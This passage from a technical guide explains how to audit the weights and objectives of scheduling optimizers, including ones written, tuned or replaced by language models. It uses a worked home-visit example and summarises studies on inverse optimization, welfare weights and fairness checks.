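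This can go badly wrong even when the fit is perfect. Suppose the service's weights are equal, but one day the dispatcher cancels two Town visits to fit in a sixth patient in Valley, as a favour to a colleague. The auditor has records of that day and nine ordinary ones. For any Valley weight b up to 2, the ordinary days have no loss and the day of the favour has a loss of 2 − b. The total loss reaches its minimum of zero when b is 2. Because of one favour, the auditor would report that the service counts a late visit in Valley twice as much as one in Town.

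In *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, Kitaoka (2026) warns that methods that try to reproduce imperfect decisions learn "compromise weights". He proposes looking instead for weights that lead to plans at least as good as the past ones on every measure. In tests on synthetic and real data, his method predicted such plans better in 14 of 15 comparisons. The method is sensible for designing a new objective, but it doesn't tell the auditor what objective the old decisions followed. It also wouldn't help with the favour, because with 40 crew-hours nobody can improve that day's plan in one place without making it worse in the other. The auditor would do better to separate the plans the software proposed from the ones staff changed, and analyse each group on its own.

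Calculating the loss means finding the best of what may be millions of possible plans, and doing so again for each new set of weights. The cutting-plane method avoids listing them all:

1. Take a few alternative plans for each day and find the weights that make the observed plans look best in comparison.
2. Give those weights to a solver and have it find the best plan for each day.
3. If the solver's plan beats the observed one by more than the loss already allowed for that day, add it to the alternatives and find new weights.
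4. Stop when the solver finds no such plan.

In the Town and Valley example, suppose the first guess for Valley's weight is 5. The solver finds a plan with 20 Town and 10 Valley visits that scores 10, while the observed plan scores 25 (lower is better). Compared with that plan, the observed plan has no loss only if the weight is 2 or less. If the next guess is 1.5, the solver finds no better plan and the search ends with 1.5 as the answer, although 0.3 would have passed the same test.

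All of this assumes the auditor knows which plans were possible. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026), a study of log transport, points out that real schedules rarely follow only the rules written into the planning model. Suppose the home-visit service has only one car that can handle the Valley road, and that car can make five visits a day. The usual schedule is then best for any positive Valley weight, even 10. An auditor who didn't know about the car would still report a weight of at most 2, and might recommend changing the weights even though the service needs another car.

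### The production planners at Dow

In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied the method to human production planners at a plant run by the chemical company Dow. The plant makes eight products in a fixed order on a single production unit, and the planners decide how long each production run should last. Dixit's team asked a planner which goals might matter and turned seven of them into cost terms. These were the cost of holding stock, four penalties for stock above or below its target range at the start or end of a run, and two penalties for cycles of irregular length and for gaps in production.

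The team inferred the weights from 50 of 70 past plans and tested the predictions on the other 20, repeating this for five random splits. The inferred weight on the cost of holding stock was zero. This was surprising because most production-planning models include that cost, and it was the only one of the seven that the team could easily quantify. A model that minimized holding cost alone predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept.

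Dixit and colleagues then turned the weights into 11 hypotheses and asked an expert planner about each.

| Hypothesis | Planner's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Planners don't directly consider the cost of holding stock | True |
| 2. Avoiding too little stock matters more than avoiding too much | True |
| 3. Stock at the end of a run matters more than at the start | False |
| 4. Consistent cycle lengths are important | True |
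| 5. Planners strongly want to reduce downtime | True |
| 6. Planners balance avoiding gaps against keeping stock in range | False |
| 7. Planners care more about the early part of the plan | True |
| 8. Avoiding low stock matters more in the early part | True |
| 9. Consistent cycles matter more in the later part | True |
| 10. Stock at the start of a run matters more than at the end | True |
| 11. Planners focus on some products more than others | True |

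The third and tenth hypotheses contradict each other because they come from different models. The first model used the same weights for the whole 200-period plan and put more weight on avoiding low stock at the end of a run than at the start. When the team let the weights differ between four stretches of the plan, the start got more weight than the end, most clearly in the early periods. The planner agreed with the second model, because later updates to the plan leave more chances to correct the end of a run than its start. An auditor who used only the first model would have reported the wrong priority.

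The sixth hypothesis failed for much the same reason as the analysis of the dispatcher's favour. The planner explained that idling the plant is very rarely worthwhile, so planners don't normally trade gaps in production against stock. But the past plans contained a few short gaps, possibly with causes outside the model. A weight high enough to forbid gaps couldn't have reproduced those plans.

The zero weight on the cost of holding stock also needs careful interpretation. The planners never calculate this cost, but they keep stocks within target ranges, and Dixit and colleagues stress that the cost still matters. The upper limits of those ranges may already reflect it. The team's formula also penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes weak weights towards zero. An auditor who finds a zero weight on, say, patients' waiting time should check whether another term already covers it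 before accusing anyone of ignoring it.

The planner confirmed nine of the 11 hypotheses, but an interview is a weak test. Few planners would deny that they want to avoid downtime, and the list of possible goals came from a planner in the first place. The planner confirmed the last hypothesis only in general terms and did not say whether the inferred weights identified the right products. A high weight on avoiding shortages of one product might just mean that forecasts keep underestimating its demand. The team also treated the plans of several planners as the work of one.

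The two rejections are more useful to an auditor, because they show that a model can predict plans reasonably well and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Inferred weights are therefore hypotheses, and before reporting them as the organization's priorities, an auditor should ask the decision-makers about them, probe the software if there is any, and test whether the weights predict decisions under conditions that weren't in the data.

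### Who gains more and who counts for more

When the decisions rank people, the auditor faces a further ambiguity. A programme may put a group first because its members gain more from help, or because it values a given gain more highly when they receive it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, separate these explanations for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. They write the value of enrolling household i, from the programme's point of view, as

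valueᵢ = gᵢ × (v₁E₁ᵢ + v₂E₂ᵢ + v₃E₃ᵢ + a).

The three E terms are the programme's effects on the household's consumption, its young children's sick days and its older children's missed school days. Each v is the value the programme places on the corresponding effect, and a is the value of enrolling a household regardless of these effects. The welfare weight gᵢ depends on characteristics such as income, household size and whether the head of the household is indigenous.

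The first step is to estimate the programme's effects on households. Administrators had randomly chosen 320 villages to start in 1998, while another 186 waited until 2000, so the researchers could compare similar households with and without the money. The second step is to find the values and welfare weights that best explain how the programme's poverty score ranked 7,767 households, allowing for random error in the ranking.

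Being indigenous raised a household's priority in the score by 0.606 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.581 to 0.634), compared with households of similar income, size, age and education. But indigenous households also gained much more consumption from the programme. Björkegren and colleagues calculate that if PROGRESA had kept the same values for outcomes and given every household the same welfare weight, the increase would have been 1.987.

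The actual score therefore gave indigenous households less priority than their gains would have justified, which implies a lower welfare weight. The estimate is −0.174, with an interval from −0.225 to −0.042, where zero would mean equal weight. This means that a gain to an indigenous household counted for about 84% as much as the same gain to a similar non-indigenous household, with an interval from about 80% to 96%.

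The ranking and the effects aren't enough to reach this result, because favouritism alone could explain any ranking if the programme placed no value on its effects. To exclude this, Björkegren and colleagues assume that some characteristics change how much a household gains but not how much weight the programme gives that household. They use details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If the designers had preferences about such details, the method could misclassify those preferences as a concern with outcomes.

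The sign of the estimate also depends on choices that the interval doesn't cover. The main model measures consumption on a logarithmic scale, so an extra peso matters more to a poor household. With a linear scale, the welfare weight on indigenous households turns positive. It is also positive when estimated from only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking, although that interval nearly includes zero. In both cases the weight is still smaller, relative to the weights on other characteristics, than the ranking alone suggests. There is therefore good evidence that PROGRESA favoured indigenous households much less than its ranking suggests, but weaker evidence that it valued their gains less than those of other households.

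None of this shows what the designers intended, since they may have expected different effects. The government revised the score in 2003 to give more priority to older and smaller households, but the revision also moved the implied weight on indigenous households to 0.062 (interval 0.005 to 0.196). That is very close to the 0.065 from the researchers' 2023 survey, which asked Mexican residents which households should come first. Changing some terms of a score can evidently shift the implied weight on a group that wasn't the reason for the change.

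VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), in which the researchers explain their work to a wider audience, calls the result a "value audit" and suggests that civil society groups could run one without the government's permission. They would need the ranking and good estimates of who benefits, preferably from a randomized pilot. Such evidence is available for few schedulers. The home-visit service may not know how much a late visit harms a patient in Valley compared with one in Town. Even if probing showed that Valley's weight was 0.5, the auditor couldn't tell whether the service cares less about people in Valley or believes that waiting harms them less.

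### Weights that change over time

An auditor who looks at several years of decisions can't assume that the weights stayed the same. In *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, Cha (2025) estimates a separate set of weights for each period but adds a penalty for changing them:

minimize [misfit₁(w₁) + … + misfit_T(w_T)] + λ × [d(w₂, w₁) + … + d(w_T, w_T₋₁)].

Here w₁ to w_T are the weights in each of the T periods, and the misfit measures how badly a period's weights explain its decision. The function d measures the distance between the weights of neighbouring periods, and λ sets how heavily changes are penalised. If λ is zero, the auditor estimates each period separately, and if it is very large, the weights are the same in every period.

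Estimating the weights separately from each decision can be unreliable, even when perfect data would make each estimate exact. In some problems, a small error in the recorded decision produces a large error in the weights. Cha tested this on two invented systems, loosely modelled on hospital capacity and power dispatch. The true weights were known and changed over time, first drifting and then jumping, and the recorded decisions contained noise.

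| Method | Estimated movement of the weights, as a multiple of the true movement (hospital, power) | Average error in the weights (hospital, power) |
|---|---|---|
| Each period separately | 57.91, 94.86 | 1.30, 3.08 |
| Neighbouring periods linked | 0.96, 0.64 | 1.32, 2.51 |
| One fixed set of weights | 0, 0 | 1.78, 3.17 |

In the hospital example, the separate estimates were about as accurate on average as the linked ones, but they changed 58 times as much as the true weights. An auditor who used them to study a scheduler month by month could report many policy changes that never happened.

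Even the linked estimates were slow to recover from a sudden change. In a separate test with the largest jump, they took about 146 periods to recover in the hospital example and hadn't recovered after 200 in the power example. These are simulations, so the delays are weak evidence about any real system. But a software update that resets a weight overnight is this kind of jump, and an auditor who knows the release dates can start a new estimate at each release.

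In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give a fast method for estimating weights that don't drift, updating the estimate after every decision. They prove a limit on the method's regret, the total amount by which its choices fall short. The limit grows in proportion to the number of weights but not with the number of decisions, and a version of it holds even if the person making the decisions doesn't optimize. But low regret doesn't mean that the estimated weights are right. In Town and Valley, an estimate of 0.01 for Valley would predict every ordinary day perfectly, although the true weight is 1.

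Apparent drift can also come from a fixed rule that responds to circumstances. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) includes a simulated planner who assigns workers to shifts with an objective that depends on conditions such as demand. Suppose a home-visit dispatcher has always been willing to pay more for overtime on days with over 45 requests. In a busy winter, the inferred weight on avoiding overtime would fall, and an auditor might conclude that the service had started to care less about its nurses' hours. Comparing that winter's busy days with busy days in earlier years would show that the rule had not changed.

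## Optimizers that AI systems write, tune or replace

An auditor who infers a dispatcher's weights can ask the dispatcher whether the inferred weights are right. Nobody can answer with the same authority if an AI system wrote the objective, chose the weights or made the allocation itself. Each of these cases needs its own kind of audit. The auditor still has a formula to examine in the first two, but has only instructions in ordinary language in the third.

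### Formulas written by language models

A manager can now describe a scheduling problem in a paragraph and have a language model write the mathematics and the solver code. Developers usually test such systems by comparing the best score the code finds with a known answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *OptArgus* that code can reach the right score while solving the wrong problem. For the worst language model they tested, 31.1% of the formulations with the right score contained an error.

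This could easily happen in Town and Valley. Suppose the code omits the limit of 10 requests in Valley. With 40 crew-hours, it still schedules 30 Town visits and 5 Valley visits, so it reports 5 late visits and passes the test. On a day with 60 crew-hours, it would schedule 15 visits for Valley's 10 patients and report −5 late visits.

Li and colleagues catalogue 83 types of error, of which 18 concern the objective. Several of the 18 would change who waits at the home-visit service:

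| Error | Manager's instruction | What the formula does |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement treated as a preference | Insulin injections must take place before noon | Charges a small penalty for a late injection, so the software delays some to save driving |
| Preference treated as a requirement | Send the usual nurse if possible | Bans all other nurses, so patients get no visit when theirs is ill |
| Worst case replaced by a total | Keep the share of people waiting low in whichever place is worse off | Minimizes the total number of late visits |
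| Wrong range | Count late visits in both places | Counts only Town's, which gives Valley a weight of zero |
| Repeated counting | Count each late visit once | Counts it once for every nurse on duty, which multiplies its weight |
| Ranked goals merged | Minimize late visits first, then driving | Adds the two together, so a long enough detour justifies a late visit |

The third error would undo the manager's deliberate decision. The instruction leads to the even-handed plan of 24 Town and 8 Valley visits, but the substituted total brings back the plan in which only Valley waits, and the solver reports success in both cases.

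A system also called OptArgus looks for these errors. A coordinating agent sends each case to specialist agents for the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code, then merges their findings. Li and colleagues compared the system with a single call to the same language model, using the same catalogue of errors.

| Test | Single call | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formulations that raised no alarm (484 cases) | 48.3% | 85.3% |
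| Planted errors whose exact type came first in the report (1,266 cases) | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| F1 score on objective errors that language models made unprompted (92 cases) | 0.404 | 0.541 |

The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were right, and 1 is perfect. OptArgus still raises a false alarm on about one correct formulation in seven, so it is better used as a second check than as proof. The result on objective errors is uncertain because only 92 of the 6,292 formulations had them, compared with 1,126 that had errors in their variables. Objective errors may be rare there because benchmark problems usually state exactly what to minimize, something managers often don't do.

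A faulty formulation may be mostly correct, so it makes sense to check it part by part. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective*, examined 100 wrong formulations by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found errors in, on average, a third of the components in each.

### Falsification tests

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, propose changing a number in the problem, solving it again and checking whether the result moves as optimization theory requires. This avoids relying on one language model's opinion of another's work. The tester needs to know each number's role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, but not the right answer.

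The simplest test is to add capacity and check that the best plan gets no worse, since the old plan is still available. Suppose a language model is meant to limit crew-hours to 40 but writes T + 2V ≥ 40 instead of T + 2V ≤ 40, where T and V are the numbers of visits scheduled in Town and Valley. The code schedules all 40 visits, which take 50 hours, and reports that none are late. The auditor then raises the crew-hours from 40 to 60. A correct model would go from 5 late visits to none. The faulty model now requires at least 60 hours of work when the visits take only 50, so the solver reports that no plan is possible, which proves that the formula is wrong.

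The other main tests work in the same way:

| Test | Change | Correct response | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Solve with 20, 30 and 40 crew-hours | 20, 10 and 5 late visits, so the second ten extra hours help no more than the first | Later hours help more than earlier ones because the code uses the number as a multiplier |
| Limit | Make a Valley visit take 1,000 hours | 10 late visits, as if the service had banned visits to Valley | Still 5 late visits, because the code ignores the new number and uses 2 hours |
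| Symmetry | Exchange all of Town's numbers with Valley's | Still 5 late visits | The score falls from 10 to 5 because the code contains a hidden weight of 3 on Valley |

The theory behind the curvature test assumes that plans can include fractions of a visit, so the tester has to allow them temporarily. The symmetry test is particularly useful for auditing objectives because it can reveal that a formula favours one group. The test is valid only if the instructions treat the two places alike apart from their numbers. If the manager asked for extra weight on Valley, for example, the score should change.

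Li and Hai tried their tests on 326 correct models and thousands of copies with planted errors. The tests flagged none of the correct models and caught 56.1% of the 3,361 errors in the five core categories. They caught every formula that maximized when it should have minimized, but only 44.2% of missing objective terms. Among the error types that the tests can in principle detect, nearly a quarter of the errors left the best score unchanged, so comparison with a known answer would have missed them. The tests caught 40.4% of those.

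An older method cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags the model if the score changes by less than 5%. It flagged 54.9% of the same correct models, because the score barely changes when an organization loses capacity it wasn't using.

These figures come from a favourable setting in which the tester had a correct description of each problem's structure. When the tester had only the text and the candidate formula, detection across all the planted errors fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, and detection of missing constraints fell to zero. If a language model leaves out a rule, its formula contains no sign of the omission.

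Li and Hai illustrate this with a bakery chain that pays to open depots and may ship only from open ones. They deleted the rule that one of the depots must be open to ship. The total cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150, and the $610 difference is exactly what it costs to open that depot. The tests did not detect the error, but someone who checked the bill by hand would have noticed it.

False alarms also return in practice, because a language model has to work out each number's role from the text and sometimes gets it wrong. In one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 of 562 formulations that had the right score. Li and Hai reviewed the 155 and found that 119 were faithful to the text. A more lenient version, which skips a test if the formula uses a number in a different role, cut the flags from 155 to 13, but it lowered the share of wrong formulations caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

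Even in the favourable setting, these tests miss some faults. They can't detect a doubling of the whole objective, but this is harmless because the best plan stays the same. They also miss a superfluous constraint if it has no effect under any of the conditions tested. If an error multiplies one number by a constant, as when minutes are entered as hours, usually only the symmetry test detects it, and only if there is a comparable place or product to swap with the affected one.

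A language model acting as a judge can fill some of these gaps. On a panel of 132 faulty and 60 correct models, a majority vote over five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 93.2% of the faults and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct models. Li and Hai recommend acting first on the faults that the tests prove, then treating the other faults the judge flags as leads.

The tests work equally well on formulas written by people, since they only require rerunning the solver. On the benchmark problems, a full set of tests took about 25 runs and 0.014 seconds. A real scheduler would take much longer, but an analyst who knows the system can avoid the main source of false alarms by listing the role of each number.

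All these checks compare a formula with its instructions, so the original equal weights in Town and Valley would pass every one. If the instructions don't mention weights, the language model has to choose some, and the manager hasn't approved these any more than a vendor's defaults. Before testing the code, the auditor should list every weight, penalty and tie-breaking rule in the formula that the instructions don't mention, and ask the manager to approve or change each one.

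### Weights tuned by machine

Some researchers keep a hand-written formula but let software choose its weights. A tuning program tries a set of weights, runs the scheduler, grades the result and tries again. The grade comes from a second formula, the tuning target, which someone also has to write.

*Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to schedulers that place computing jobs on machines. Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, first excludes the machines that can't run a job. It then rates the rest on factors such as how busy they are and picks the machine with the highest total. Operators usually weight the ratings equally. Asenov's team used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a program to suggest better weights within five attempts. In simulations, the program improved the score by 33% over fixed weights on clusters like those it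 had trained on, and by 20% on unfamiliar ones.

The score combines the time jobs take to run, the time they wait in the queue and the share that succeed, all weighted equally. The researchers wanted to remove equal weights from the scheduler, but they used equal weights in its target. They rescale each measure to lie between 0 and 1, so the trade-off between a second of waiting and a failed job depends on the scales. The printed formula also adds all three measures, although longer times are worse and a higher success rate is better. The rescaling presumably reverses the two time measures so that shorter times score higher, and an auditor would want to see that step. Because the score uses averages, it could also improve while a few users waited much longer.

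The value judgment is easier to see in *Mixed-integer optimization for multi-year military aircraft fleet management* (Vescovi, Cestari and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two officers of the Italian Air Force. Their planner decides when each of 25 aircraft flies and when it enters one of five maintenance docks. Its objective has five terms, and the paper describes balancing them as difficult even for experts. The team therefore used Bayesian optimization, which learns from each trial which weights to try next. The target to be minimized is

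distance from the ideal spread of flight hours + 10,000 × empty dock-months.

The ideal spread staggers the aircraft so that they don't all need a major inspection at once. Vescovi and colleagues describe the 10,000 as a scaling factor that makes the two terms comparable, and they note in a footnote that they used the same value in every test. The factor also sets the trade-off between the terms, so one dock standing empty for a month counts as much as all 25 aircraft ending a year 400 flight hours each from the ideal. That is a large deviation, since an aircraft flies at most 2,000 hours between major inspections. The rate may suit an air force short of docks, but a commander should decide whether it does.

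The target had a large effect on the weights. For a fleet with few flight hours left, the team manually set weights of 0.4 on keeping the docks full and 0.5 on spreading the flying evenly. The tuning program set them to 0.924 and 0.074, raising the ratio between the two from 0.8 to about 12.5. The tuned weights left fewer docks empty and brought the fleet closer to the ideal spread. But the target rewards both of these results, and the tuned weights were compared with only one set of manual weights. The target has no term for flying the same amount each month, so weights that made monthly flying less steady would not score worse for it.

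A tuning program could cancel a fairness rule in the same way. Suppose the home-visit service changes its objective to

late visits + c × (gap between the shares of people waiting in Town and Valley).

With c set to 10, the software chooses the even-handed plan. When c is below 6, the software goes back to 30 Town visits and 5 Valley visits. The service then uses a tuning program to find the value of c that gives the fewest late visits. The program picks a value below 6, because that plan has 5 late visits and the even-handed plan has 8. The fairness term is still in the formula and would reassure anyone who read it, but it no longer affects who waits.

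An auditor should therefore translate the tuning target into trade-off rates, as for any other objective, and check whether it leaves out any terms in the scheduler's formula. The manager can protect an omitted term by adding it to the target or by limiting the search, such as by forbidding any value of c below 7. The auditor also needs the cases on which the program was tuned, since weights that suit a quiet month may do badly in a busy one. The manager's approval of the old weights doesn't cover the new ones that each tuning run produces.

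### Language models that allocate directly

The home-visit service could also give a language model the day's requests and have it decide who gets a visit, without a formula. There would be no formula weights to read, and the closest thing to a written objective would be the prompt. SR 26-2, the American guidance for banks, excludes such systems.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) is the most realistic experiment on this. It used real records of households seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis. Language models compared the households two at a time, and a statistical method turned the comparisons into a ranking. The rankings changed from run to run, differed between models and disagreed with the official vulnerability scores. They predicted caseworkers' decisions worse than the official scores did, and those weren't good predictors either.

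In a smaller test with ten pairs of households, the models' choices broadly resembled those of ordinary people for the same pairs. Evidently, a model can give plausible answers to simple choices without producing a reliable ranking.

Part of the inconsistency may arise because the prompt mentions need and limited resources but doesn't specify whether to favour the household at greatest risk or the one that would benefit most. As Pokharel and colleagues explain, homelessness services currently put the most vulnerable first, while medical triage often prioritises by expected benefit. A caseworker would know the local rule, but a language model can't reliably follow it unless someone writes it into the prompt.

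The same team's *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) offers two checks that an organization can make before it trusts a ranking. The first looks for circles, in which the model puts patient A before B, B before C, and C before A:

consistency = 1 − (number of circles ÷ largest possible number of circles).

Five patients can produce at most five circles, so a model that produces two scores 0.6. In a large group, a model that answered at random would score about 0. The second check compares the rankings from two separate runs:

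agreement = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Five patients form ten pairs. If two pairs change order between runs, the agreement is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, which is also 0.6.

An organization needs to check consistency both within a run and between runs. A model that chose a random order for each run and kept to it would be perfectly consistent within a run but show almost no agreement between runs. On data from homelessness services and emergency departments, Llama was always the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. Neither check can detect a steady bias, because a model that put every Town patient ahead of every Valley patient, in the same order each day, would score perfectly on both.

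In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models judge fairness as people do. They had 150 people each play one of four pirates dividing ten items and judge the share they had received, and they put the same questions to several models. The models' answers matched the corresponding person's between 55% and 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. People also disagree with each other, so no model could have matched them all.

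More capable models didn't do better. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent one tested, reached 60.9%, while the much smaller Phi-4-14B reached 67.4%. The wording of the question also affected how three of the models reasoned when they could see everyone's share. They considered fair portions or envy when asked whether their own share was acceptable, but their own gain when asked whether they wanted to swap. The models almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else but left them worse off, although people sometimes did. This is only indirect evidence about a dispatcher, who divides visits among other people and has no share to protect.

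In other experiments, the model decides who gets what. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models and people distributed goods and money among others. According to Pokharel and colleagues, the models' choices often differed from people's and changed with the phrasing of the prompt and the persona assigned to the model. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) has a language model allocate resources over many rounds in 63 cases, and measures the return on the resources and the inequality among recipients. An auditor could borrow the multi-round design, because a single day's allocation can't show whether the same people lose out every time.

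### Whether the choices show stable preferences

An auditor could try to infer trade-off rates from a language model's choices, much as inverse optimization does from a human planner's. This works only if the model's choices reflect reasonably stable trade-offs, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) is the best-known case in favour. It asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, fitted a scale of values to the answers and used it to calculate exchange rates between outcomes. On GPT-4o's scale, one atheist's life was worth roughly ten Christians' lives. The paper reports that the values were robust to changes in the questions' language, syntax, framing, option labels and software context. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models and questions about religions, animals, countries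 and policies. On average, a single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

Part of the case against comes from the same paper, which also tested whether these rankings affected the models' behaviour and reports a gap between the two. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested a stricter kind of stability, using dollar values. If a model values a morning visit at $30 and an afternoon visit at $20, it should set the compensation for accepting the afternoon visit at $10. The models' judgments were not consistent in this way. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fifteen different choice tests and compares the results with preferences inferred from strategic games. It notes that no single test can reveal all the preferences it models.

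These results are compatible because a model can rank outcomes in an orderly way, yet assign them inconsistent values and fail to follow the ranking in other tasks. The GPT-4o figure is therefore weak evidence about how a language model would allocate home visits, though it is a good reason to check whether a patient's religion affects the allocation. A stable preference for one group also isn't necessarily better than one that varies at random, because the same people always lose out instead of different people each day.

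### An audit without a formula

Because results from one task may not carry over to another, the auditor has to test the allocator on the job it actually does. For the home-visit service, the audit could go like this:

1. Save the full prompt, the model's version and settings, and the day's requests exactly as the model received them.
2. Run the same day 20 times and count how often each patient gets a visit.
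3. Change the order of the patients and the wording of the prompt without changing the meaning, then run the day again.
4. Change one fact about a patient, such as an address or a religion, and leave everything else alone.
5. Offer the model a choice between one Valley patient and a growing number of Town patients to find out where its choice changes.

The last step gives a trade-off rate. Suppose the model chooses the Valley patient in 19 of 20 runs against one Town patient, in 12 against two, and in 2 against three. It then treats a Valley visit as worth a little more than two Town visits. If the rate drops below one when the auditor asks who should wait instead of who should get a visit, the manager has no single rate to approve, because the policy depends on how the question is phrased.

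The service can avoid much of this by using the language model only to read the free-text requests and record each patient's address and urgency. A conventional optimizer with approved weights could then make the allocation. The auditor would still have to compare a sample of those records with the original requests, since a patient whose urgency is misread can miss a visit. But the weights would be written down, and anyone could rerun the day's allocation and get the same result.

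## Measuring who gains and who loses

Rerunning a saved day also lets the auditor compare policies. If the home-visit service has kept its past requests, crew-hours and travel times, the auditor can run the optimizer on them with different settings and count who would have waited under each. Analysts call this a replay.

### Replaying past days

The auditor should start by replaying the current settings. If the replay doesn't reproduce the schedules the crews followed, the records are probably missing something, such as changes dispatchers made by hand. The replay program can also contain mistakes. An error in a simulation once misled the designers of the US rules for allocating lungs.

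Suppose the records of the Town and Valley service cover 20 days. The crews had the usual 40 hours on 12 days, 50 hours (enough to visit everyone) on four, and only 30 hours on the other four because of illness. Assume for now that a patient who isn't visited goes elsewhere and doesn't join the next day's list.

With equal weights, 100 of the month's 800 visits are late. All 100 are in Valley, where they make up half of the 200 requests. On the four short-staffed days, nobody in Valley gets a visit. A manager who saw only the overall rate of one late visit in eight might not worry.

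Even the figure for Valley is an average. If the same ten people there ask every day and the software breaks ties by patient number, the five with the highest numbers miss 16 visits each and the other five miss four each. The auditor therefore needs the total, the rate in each group, and the record of the worst-treated person.

One of these figures can improve while others worsen or stay the same. Suppose the service requires the same share of people to wait in each place. The crews then make 24 Town and 8 Valley visits on an ordinary day, and 18 and 6 on a short-staffed one. Late visits rise from 100 to 160, and the late rate is 20% in both places. But if ties still go by patient number, two people in Valley still miss 16 visits out of 20. To help them, the service would also have to rotate who waits.

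### Weights and constraints as controls

If a manager raises Valley's weight to help it, nothing changes on an ordinary day until the weight passes 2. Then all the waiting moves to Town.

Other schedules exist, and the auditor can find them by requiring a minimum number of Valley visits and raising it from 5 to 10.

| Town visits | Valley visits | Late in Town | Late in Valley | Total late | Valley weights that select this plan |
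|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 5 (50%) | 5 | Below 2 |
| 28 | 6 | 2 (7%) | 4 (40%) | 6 | None |
| 26 | 7 | 4 (13%) | 3 (30%) | 7 | None |
| 24 | 8 | 6 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 8 | None |
| 22 | 9 | 8 (27%) | 1 (10%) | 9 | None |
| 20 | 10 | 10 (33%) | 0 | 10 | Above 2 |

All six plans tie at a weight of exactly 2. They form the trade-off frontier, the set of plans where reducing late visits in one place means adding some in the other. The frontier depends on the manager's goals. If the manager cares only about the total and the gap between the two rates, the plans in the last two rows are no longer on it, because the plan with 24 and 8 late visits is better on both.

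Changing the weight skips the four plans in the middle because each extra Valley visit always replaces two Town visits. If that exchange raises the weighted total once, it raises it every time, so the software moves from one end of the table to the other. In a real service the visits differ in length, and the schedule would change at several weights instead of one. But a manager still couldn't tell from a weight of 1.8 how many people would wait, and that number could change abruptly. If a new road cut a Valley visit from 2 hours to 1 hour 50 minutes, a weight of 1.9, which had never helped Valley, would put all ten of its patients first.

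A constraint is a better control here because it lets the manager specify the result directly. If the service requires at least 8 on-time visits in Valley and leaves both weights at 1, the software finds the plan with 24 on-time visits in Town and 8 in Valley, which makes three more visits late. The constraint's shadow price is one late visit, because requiring a ninth on-time visit in Valley would make two more visits late in Town, a net increase of one.

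The constraint also raises the value of extra staff. Once it has moved some of the waiting to Town, an extra crew-hour goes there and prevents one late visit instead of half of one. At $60 per crew-hour, the cost of preventing a late visit falls from $120 to $60. A manager asking for a larger budget should know which rule produced the figure.

Constraints can also produce bad schedules, so the auditor should replay them on unusual days. With 30 crew-hours, a fixed minimum of 8 Valley visits leaves more than half of Town waiting. Requiring exactly equal late rates avoids that but can waste time. With 44 crew-hours, the best plan under that rule is still 24 Town and 8 Valley visits, which leaves four crew-hours unused while eight people wait. If the rule allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points, the crews could make 26 Town and 9 Valley visits. The late rates would be 13% and 10%, and only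 five people would wait.

### Backlogs under repeated optimization

Patients who don't get a visit often stay on the list. Suppose they do, and the service runs its optimizer every day with an objective that ignores how long anyone has waited. Ten people in Valley ask for a visit each day and five get one, so the backlog there grows by five a day and reaches 50 after ten days. At five visits a day, the next person in Valley to ask will wait ten days, while a person in Town still gets a visit the same day.

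The service's daily figures would not show any of this, because it makes 35 visits for every 40 new requests on both the first day and the tenth.

No schedule could prevent a backlog, because each day brings 50 hours of work for 40 hours of crew time. But the objective determines who is in it. Assume that the crews repeat the same plan every day and that each place serves its patients in order:

| Daily plan | Backlog after ten days | Wait for the next person in Town | Wait for the next person in Valley |
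|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Town, 5 Valley | 50, all in Valley | None | 10 days |
| 24 Town, 8 Valley | 60 in Town, 20 in Valley | 2.5 days | 2.5 days |
| 20 Town, 10 Valley | 100, all in Town | 5 days | None |

The original plan has the shortest backlog, with 50 people compared with 80 under the even-handed plan. The average wait for the next day's 40 patients is 2.5 days under both, but under the original plan a quarter of them wait ten days and the rest don't wait at all. A manager who compared only average waits would see no difference, and one who compared only the number of people in the backlog would prefer the plan with the ten-day waits.

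Adding a term for waiting time would spread the delay between Valley and Town. If the penalty for leaving a Valley patient unseen started at 1 and rose by 0.25 for each day already waited, it would pass 2 on the fifth day, and that patient would come before a new request from Town. People in Town would begin to wait as well, because there would be no more crew-hours than before.

The auditor should replay the days in sequence because backlogs carry over. The recorded list for day 11 contains 50 people in Valley because of the old settings, so a fair test of a new rule has to start at day 1 and let the rule build up its own backlog. Replaying each day separately also undervalues extra staff. Two more crew-hours on day 1 prevent one late visit that day and leave Valley's list one person shorter on every later day.

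### Overbooked clinics

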